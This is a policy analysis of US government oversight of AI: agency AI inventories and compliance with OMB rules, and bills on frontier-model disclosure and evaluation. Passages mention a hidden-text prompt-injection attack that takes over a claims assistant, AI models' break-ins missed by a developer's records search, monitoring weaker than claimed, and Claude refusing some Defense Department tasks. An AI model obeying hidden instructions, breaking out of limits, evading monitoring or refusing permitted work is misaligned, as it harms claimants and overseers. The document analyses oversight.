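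Suits like this may also make companies more guarded. National Law Review advises them to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That is sensible for a defendant, but it could keep the disability agency from seeing what it would most want, an engineer's candid account of why a safeguard failed.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

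The case for secrecy is strongest when an attack works and nobody has fixed the flaw it exploits. If CAISI published the white text that takes control of the claims assistant, a claimant could paste it into a letter that same day. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep rivals from learning how they train their safeguards, and they may volunteer less information to CAISI if their reports circulate widely.

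But if the developer took 60 days to fix the weakness, the disability agency would process about 6,600 claims in the meantime, at a rate of 40,000 a year. Uploads would still be switched on because nobody had told the agency to switch them off. Claimants' records and benefits would be at risk without their knowledge, and officials who vouched for the assistant would be relying in good faith on outdated evidence.

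To protect itself, the agency needs to know which versions are affected, roughly what kind of input causes the failure, what to switch off and when a fix is due. It doesn't need the attack text or the design of the safeguard. Software companies commonly publish such warnings while holding back the working exploit. The comparison isn't perfect, since even a phrase like "hidden text in attachments" gives an attacker a hint, and a warning sent to hundreds of offices may leak. These risks are a reason to send the warning first to the agencies that use the model and publish it after the fix.

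Publishing every incident would create a different problem, because a claims office couldn't use a feed of them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which cites Axios. These include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most aren't known to have caused harm. Someone with access to the details has to pick out the few that affect each kind of use.

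Technical methods may reduce how much confidential material evaluators have to handle. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods do not determine who receives the results. Before testing begins, CAISI and a developer could agree on what a warning to agencies would include and when it would be sent, while neither knows how embarrassing the findings will be.

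## Checking whether agencies have complied

Most of the evidence on whether the disability agency properly tested its claims assistant is in the agency's own files. An auditor, journalist or congressional staffer who wants to check can start with the records that agencies have to publish:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory of AI uses | Each use's purpose, stage, vendor and classification; for deployed high-impact uses, nine answers on risk management | Test results, error rates, the model's version |
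| List of common commercial AI | That the agency uses AI for everyday tasks such as transcribing meetings | Which decisions it affects, and any safeguards |
| Summaries of determinations | Why the agency decided that a presumed high-impact use wasn't one | The evidence for that decision |
| Summaries of waivers | Which practice the agency waived, and why | The full risk assessment |
| Compliance plan | Who should approve and check AI uses | Whether they did |

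A compliance plan mostly describes what an agency intends to do. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, for example, announces a directive that "will address risk management through regular assessments". A reader can ask a year later whether those assessments took place.

OMB's nine questions on risk management apply only to deployed high-impact uses, so blank answers for a pilot are normal. An agency that moves a use from "deployed" back to "pilot" no longer has to answer them. Agencies may leave a use out of the public version of their AI inventory if, for example, a FOIA exemption covers it, but they may not leave one out to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

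A risky use can easily go unnoticed in the list of common commercial AI. OMB lets agencies report twenty everyday tasks collectively, including summarizing the key points of a lengthy report. If the disability agency decided that its claims assistant wasn't high-impact, it could arguably report the tool there instead of giving it its own entry. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* describes a somewhat similar real case. Homeland Security's common list includes RelativityOne, which its customs agency uses to process FOIA requests. The software can learn from reviewers' decisions and then automatically tag documents as relevant or not, but the list gives neither its classification nor its safeguards.

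### What a completed field is worth

A completed field does not show that a test was good. For example, the disability agency could truthfully answer "yes" to the question about pre-deployment testing even if it had only watched the vendor summarize ten clean files.

Checking that an inventory's fields are complete also doesn't show whether the agency has complied. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO, Congress's auditor, found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory, although the entries say little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The two findings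 may be compatible, because an agency that writes "in progress" has answered OMB's question but hasn't yet complied.

Anyone judging the test itself needs the dated test report, the impact assessment with the reviewer's comments, the signed acceptance of risk and the monitoring records. Inspectors general and GAO have a legal right to see most agency records. A journalist can request these documents under FOIA, though the agency may withhold parts that contain internal deliberations or a vendor's confidential information.

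### Reading one entry

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field from their faces, fingerprints or documents. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the department, runs the matching software. The *AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that displays the department's data, has ICE's entry from the 2025 inventory, which the department posted in January 2026:

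| Field | ICE's answer | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and date | Deployed, 20 May 2025 | Evidence that the app is in full use, so the pilot exemption doesn't apply |
| High-impact? | Yes | Evidence that ICE accepts that it must follow the minimum practices |
| Outputs | Possible matches, with biographical details | Gap: nothing on how often a match is wrong |
| Vendor | NEC, through CBP; ICE has no contract with it | Warning sign: ICE may have no right of its own to NEC's test results |
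| Data for training and evaluation | ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models; see CBP's entry | Warning sign: ICE has to test its own use, whoever runs the model |
| Authorization to operate | Yes | Evidence of a security review, not of accuracy |
| Demographic variables | None | Gap: error rates can differ by race even if race isn't an input |
| Pre-deployment testing | In progress | Warning sign: officers had been using the app for eight months |
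| Impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe, appeals | In progress | Gap in January; a breach after 3 April unless ICE had a waiver |
| Operator training | "Development of monitoring protocols" is in progress | Warning sign: this answers the question about monitoring, so perhaps nobody checked the form |
| Potential impacts | ICE will identify them in the impact assessment | Warning sign: use came before the analysis |

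The unfinished answers did not yet breach M-25-21 in January, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. A checker should read CBP's entry next and ask what photographs CBP tested the software on. If CBP used well-lit pictures from border crossings, the results may not hold for a picture taken on a dark street.

### What agencies reported after the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies. It had also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any uses that didn't comply. NASA still hadn't finished its independent review.

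Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it with a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), Commerce and Transportation neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept that excuse because people knew the deadline was coming.

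Almost no agency reported a waiver, and the one FedScoop described, at Los Alamos, was for a use that didn't need it. Under M-24-10, by contrast, agencies obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of 227 uses that affected rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Some agencies probably kept using AI without finishing the required work or getting a formal exception, since it seems unlikely that they had become thorough enough to need hardly any exceptions.

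Government-wide figures show a similar pattern. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on risk. That includes uses for which agencies described a required practice as still in progress. Brookings published the figure in mid-April, so it doesn't reflect later updates. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register of the same entries, lists an appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. That is very few, even though some of the other 429 are pilots or not yet in use, so their agencies didn't have to answer.

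The totals are a poor measure of growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that some agencies list statistical programming languages such as R as separate AI uses and others don't.

### Homeland Security and Justice since April

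Homeland Security posted its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the risk sections for its high-impact uses, of which it has more than 50. But it had also made changes that a reader could notice only by comparing the new file with the old one:

- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and deleted the risk answers it had previously given.
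- ICE moved a license plate reader back to a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its risk answers, all of which had said "in progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated noncitizens' likelihood of absconding since 2019.

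The CBP downgrade is the most serious of these for anyone checking compliance, because M-25-21 requires the agency to publish a justification. The department did give one when it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition. It said officers use the database as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions, a claim that outsiders can at least dispute. The Transportation Security Administration made the opposite change, raising a screening tool to high-impact and describing its safeguards, though it said an appeal process was "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained.

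An agency can overwrite its inventory at any time, so anyone checking compliance should save a dated copy of each version and compare the copies row by row.

As of August, the Justice Department still hadn't posted an update. Its January inventory listed nine deployed high-impact uses at the FBI, and the bureau hadn't completed the risk management requirements for any of them. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department called the inventory incomplete because it had withheld some information under legal restrictions. In FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), Katie Noyes, the bureau's Chief AI Officer, said it had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. The FBI may have approved many of the additional uses since January, and it said they would appear in the next yearly inventory. Noyes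 also described a review board that tests each use. That testing may be good, but the public record contains no evidence of it.

### Judging a reclassification

A downgrade can be correct. For example, a general office assistant such as Copilot isn't obviously a principal basis for any decision. But a downgrade can remove all seven duties at once, so it deserves more scrutiny than most other inventory changes.

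Brookings matched entries from the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had reclassified 175 uses from the old risk categories as high-impact and downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at Justice, including software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, agencies justified the downgrade by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies across the government now label 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not".

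Offices also apply the test differently. ICE gave that label to uses whose output wasn't a principal basis for action, whereas CBP classified uses as high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the *sole* basis. Two Justice offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classified it as high-impact. PATTERN has helped determine who is eligible for early release, so the other office's decision is hard to defend if it uses the tool in the same way.

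Comparing similar agencies can also show where to look. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found two high-impact uses among nearly 450 at HHS, compared with 59 per cent of those at Veterans Affairs. The departments do different work, and HHS may have classified every use correctly. But OMB lists health among its interests, and HHS downgraded every use it had considered risky the year before, including one that analyzes data on the parents or guardians of separated migrant children. A staffer could reasonably ask for the written determination on that use first.

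### Finding uses that are not in the inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows why an AI inventory with no high-impact uses may mean little. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026), the agency published no inventories from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them high-impact.

In September, the SBA's inspector general found a pilot that wasn't in the inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, using software that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent. The inspector general considered this high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed. The inspector general has the better argument, since fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Even if the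 pilot qualified for an exemption from the minimum practices, it should have been in the inventory, because OMB requires agencies to list pilots.

The Palantir contract was visible in federal contracting documents, so anyone checking an agency can search those documents for AI products and compare the results with the agency's inventory. In its compliance plan for M-24-10, the Justice Department promised a similar internal check of procurement, privacy and technology records. But even a diligent agency can miss some AI. For example, the department's inspector general reported that vendors may build AI into products without the FBI being able to verify it, because the bureau doesn't usually get the technical details.

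### What GAO has found

GAO has been checking agencies' AI inventories for several years. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, it told 15 of them to correct or complete theirs. It separately recommended that Homeland Security check that its entries were accurate, and the department agreed. ICE's listing of the translation tool as not yet deployed suggests that the department still doesn't check its entries reliably.

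In March 2026, GAO (2026) examined OMB's guidance rather than agencies' conduct. It compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified, and found that OMB had fully addressed two: staff skills, and expanding AI systems while protecting privacy. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that OMB had only partly addressed the other eight, including how to evaluate a model without exposing sensitive information. The disability agency could therefore follow all of OMB's guidance and still have no agreed way to show that its tests protected claimants' privacy.

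Auditors can partly fill the gap with a framework GAO published in 2021, which has questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring. To check privacy, according to GAO (2026), an auditor reads the agency's assessments to see whether the methods, test plans and results reveal any problems, and how promptly the agency fixed them. An auditor learns much more from this than from a "yes" in an inventory.

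### Who can enforce the memorandum

Since M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, the government must enforce it itself. Within each agency, the Chief AI Officer is responsible for this, but works for the same leadership that may want to use an AI tool. OMB, which also has the job of speeding up agencies' use of AI, can demand an agency's records and put pressure on it through the budget. But the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses the April deadline, and FedScoop's reports on that deadline and on Homeland Security's late update mention no case in which OMB ordered an agency to switch off a tool.

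GAO and the inspectors general can obtain evidence that outsiders can't. They can only recommend changes, but they do follow up. For example, the SBA accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, and the inspector general will close them only after seeing proof that the agency has acted.

Congress has stronger powers. It can hold hearings, attach conditions to an agency's funding or write the duties into law, as it did with the inventories. In May, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would make the SBA report on its AI use every year.

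If a claimant sues the disability agency under another law, a missing test might help show that the decision was unreasonable. But the claimant would first have to know that the agency had used AI, and might have to learn this from the inventory.

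## How much governments should be able to obtain, and from whom

The disability agency could publish every record OMB asks for and still not know how the model behind its claims assistant did in the developer's own tests. People disagree about whether governments should have a legal right to those results. One question is how much a government should be able to obtain. The options range from only what companies volunteer to having an evaluator work in the developer's office. The other question is who should have to provide the information, since developers aren't the only ones who know something about a model.

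Much of the argument is about whether officials who have seen the test results may stop a model. A law can require disclosure without giving anyone that power, as California's SB 53 does, so people can object to licensing without objecting to reporting.

### Voluntary sharing

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is a prominent advocate of letting companies decide what to disclose. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower AI development under common rules, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him arguing that companies already have commercial reasons to be careful, because a developer whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge product-liability claims and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.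 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Sacks's argument works best for ordinary failures. If the claims assistant leaks medical records, the agency can cancel the contract and the claimants may be able to sue. The argument works less well for a catastrophe. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once damages exceed that amount. Someone who sues after a disaster also has to prove what the developer knew. Amodei wants to keep liability but argues that it can't ensure safety on its own. The blogger thezvi agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

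### Published frameworks and summaries

California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed similar national rules in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports. It would also have required that incidents be reported to CAISI and that large developers use licensed auditors.

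Publishing safety test results lets anyone use them. A claims office needs no clearance or confidentiality agreement to read a system card, and rivals or former employees may notice errors in it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports publishing test summaries, frameworks and system cards, and also supports regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

The developer still writes the document. thezvi doubts that any requirements for a risk report could stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy.

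The Trump administration opposed even this level of disclosure in Utah, where a Republican bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

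### Compulsory reports of test results

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report test results to the government in confidence. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would restore part of that duty. The bill would require reports of critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of how long it lasts.

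A confidential report can include details that a public one must omit, such as an attack that still works. A regulator can also ask every developer the same question and compare the answers, which no single developer can do. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and Congress could give the same option to federal agencies that buy a model.

But a developer can report only what it has found. When Anthropic searched its records in July for break-ins by its models, it missed an incident that came to light only when staff gathered material for an outside evaluator. This is a good argument for letting governments obtain more than developers' reports.

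### Compulsory access and the Amodei proposal

Amodei made the most detailed recent case for compulsory access on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a fuller summary, in which the law would cover only companies at the frontier:

- Each company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
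- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
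- A qualified agency, such as CAISSI, would set capability thresholds that a model could pass only if its safety had improved to match.

The first three principles are about information. Serious incidents would become public, but companies could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it. In his September essay, Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

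Amodei rejects relying on self-regulation because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Embedded evaluators can look for problems the developer hasn't thought to report. Anthropic already has some, but thezvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised. Thezvi supports compulsory audits but wants Amodei to explain what would happen to a company that fails one.

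Others think the proposal is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Better information wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no evaluator could make such a system safe.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, on the day it came out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies building custom models cannot.

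In August he had also criticized an earlier idea for a body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up. His full remarks are in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

The complaint about queues applies to approval requirements. A developer that has to send in a test report on the day of release doesn't have to wait for anyone. The complaint about costs does apply to disclosure, but Amodei's plan would exempt the small companies Sacks mentions unless they reached the frontier.

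Sacks has a stronger point when he asks who the evaluators would be. He says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, extends the charge to most of the AI safety field and notes that Anthropic has just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which is somewhat reassuring, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's good character. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic proposed barring evaluators with financial ties to the developer and creating a system to rate and assign evaluators. A ban on financial ties wouldn't cover friendships or former colleagues, so the government would need to assign the evaluators itself.

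Anthropic also gave its critics some evidence when a draft bill it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in September. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said that congressional offices had wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. Cimino conceded that the wording on overriding state laws needed to change. The episode is a good reason to judge a disclosure rule by its text, whoever proposed it, although companies often draft bills and this one would still have regulated Anthropic.

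### The bills in Congress after the November elections

Several members of Congress want more than voluntary disclosure:

| Proposal | What developers would provide | Who would get it | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, incident and risk reports; access for licensed verifiers at the very largest companies | The public, Commerce, verifiers, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
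| American AI Security Act | The model, and information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment | The NSA | Generally, until the developer acts on the NSA's recommendations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Detailed information on frontier models before deployment | The Energy Department | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, models for testing, employee-like access | Regulators and evaluators; the public for serious incidents | Yes, including during training |

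Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view that outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

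Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Energy Department bill. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that it could let the department nationalize a model it considered too dangerous, and that fewer people will want to develop more advanced AI if the government can take their company. This is a strong objection to nationalization, but Congress could drop that provision and keep the duty to hand over information.

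The FRONTIER Act has the best-developed disclosure rules, but Trahan is rewriting it. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the original bill after the House referred it to committees on 23 July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January.

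Congress may get some of the information sooner. From January, Democrats will chair the committees, which can subpoena companies' records under existing powers. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups expect to investigate. A subpoena can produce very candid documents, but only from the company and on the subject that a committee has chosen.

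### Should duties attach to companies or to models?

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both start from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should start from the company instead. A developer might be covered if, for example, it spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

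They argue, first, that training computation is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, whose answers improve when it has more time to work on a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training computation almost certainly fell below the threshold.

The computation is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on practice problems that an older model used 4 × 10^25 operations to write. The developer must report if the law counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counts only the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just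 under the reporting threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that some dangers come from what a company does, whichever model it is training. Their examples are the handling of secret research methods and the possibility that an insider sabotages safety systems. METR's finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested also concerns the company's practices, and a report on a single model might well omit it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main task, for now, is to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are, and for that a regulator needs information about the whole company.

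A threshold based on company spending has gaps too. Biden's order set its computing threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one because a fairly cheap model might be dangerous in that field. A spending threshold would miss a small laboratory that trained such a model. An agency deciding whether to buy a model also needs test results for the exact version on offer, however well it understands the company.

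The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it counts a company as a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. But the bill text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) also keeps the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model, counting later training. A company that spent $2 billion on a dozen models, each trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, would presumably have no obligations under the bill, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover it.

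### What other parties know

Developers have most of the safety test information, but others see things that developers don't, or would rather not report:

| Source | What it may know that others don't | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, failures in training, tests it stopped or never ran | Has the most to lose from disclosure |
| Cloud provider | Who is renting large amounts of computing power, and when | Doesn't see test results, and may be a developer itself |
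| Vendor | The added instructions and filters, and complaints from all its customers | May know little about the underlying model |
| Deploying agency | Errors on real cases, and their effects on people | Sees only its own use |
| Outside auditor | Whether the company's records support its claims | Sees what its access allows |
| Whistleblower | What managers knew and left out | May see only part of the picture, and risks a career |

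Cloud providers could report large training runs by companies unknown to regulators. An earlier Senate bill, available from GovInfo, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee cloud infrastructure and advanced chips along with frontier models. A government can use reports from cloud providers to identify whom to question, but a claims office would need other evidence to find out whether a model obeys hidden instructions.

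Employees may know about concerns that don't appear in any test report. VandeHei and Allen mention an Axios report from November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of that report. The employees could be wrong, but a regulator who heard their concerns would know which models to ask about first.

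The government can learn from the agencies that deploy AI without any new power over private companies. OMB could require every agency with a high-impact AI use to report its error rates and the model version it tested. If ten agencies used the same model to summarize documents, each could then see where the other nine had found failures. The reports would add to agencies' paperwork and wouldn't reveal anything about unreleased models, but they would provide evidence on missed diagnoses and similar errors, which most of the proposed laws for developers don't cover.

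### Small firms and fixed costs

Sacks is right that a fixed cost hurts a small company more. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent audit costs $5 million a year. Over three years, that is 0.15 per cent of the $10 billion that a very large developer must have spent to come under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. For a company on the $1 billion threshold, it is 1.5 per cent. For a startup that raised $20 million, it would be three quarters of the money, but the bill wouldn't require the startup to be audited. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

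If Congress exempts every small developer, it won't learn about every dangerous model. Smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen give this as the safety advocates' reply to Sacks.

A shortage of auditors may delay even companies that can afford them. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* gives the hypothetical example of three licensed firms with nine-month waiting lists, which would keep new competitors out as effectively as a ban. The sponsors foresaw this risk and would have GAO study the market for auditors every year. If a shortage appeared, Congress could let developers file their own results on time and have them audited later.

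### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Compulsory reports could put every developer's trade secrets in one office, along with working attacks on every American frontier model. That office would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, however severe the penalties for officials who leak.

Much of that risk comes from copying the material. Evaluators could instead read it at the developer's office and send the government only their conclusions, the number of attacks that worked, and the versions affected. But then nobody else could check their reasoning. A regulator might reasonably demand a copy only when it disputes the findings.

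### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish a risk assessment forces it to express opinions it doesn't hold.

Courts are more tolerant of rules that require factual disclosures about a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in a lawyer's advertising, as long as the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers where their meat comes from.

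In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked two of the state's disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. California would have received those assessments in confidence, so a developer could challenge a requirement to report confidentially as well as one to report publicly.

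Both laws asked companies for their views on controversial speech. The number of hidden-instruction attacks that changed a model's output is more like a crash-test result, and carmakers already have to report safety defects to the government. A duty to state whether a model's remaining risk is "acceptable" is easier to challenge, because experts disagree on that judgment. OMB's principle of "ideological neutrality" would be an even riskier basis for a compulsory report. The First Amendment therefore gives governments more reason to ask for test conditions and results instead of opinions than to give up on requiring disclosure. Regulators would then lose some of the developer's reasoning, which can be the most useful part of a safety report.

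### Whether officials could use what they receive

Reports are useful to the government only if someone there can understand them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish testing by a deadline, so the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

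Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness. If five developers each released or substantially modified a covered model six times a year, the NSA would have to do 30 reviews. At 30 days each, two or three would be in progress at any time, or about five if the NSA always used the extension. An agency with one good team would miss most of its deadlines, and the law would cause delay without producing much information.

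This is a reason to hire people before setting the deadlines, and to start with a few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster than a private market built from scratch. Reading ordinary reports takes fewer experts than testing every release, and officials who read them will learn what to ask next.

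### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials might also use what they learn to punish a company they dislike. Critics of compulsory disclosure can point to the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. They later disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

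In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. By March, the government had designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the Defense Department had begun removing Claude from its systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations let the government stop contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

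Anthropic won the first case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the designation under a defense procurement statute was unlawful and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and could not articulate a basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the ruling.

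Anthropic lost the other case. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the company's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. Judge Gregory Katsas found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. He also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

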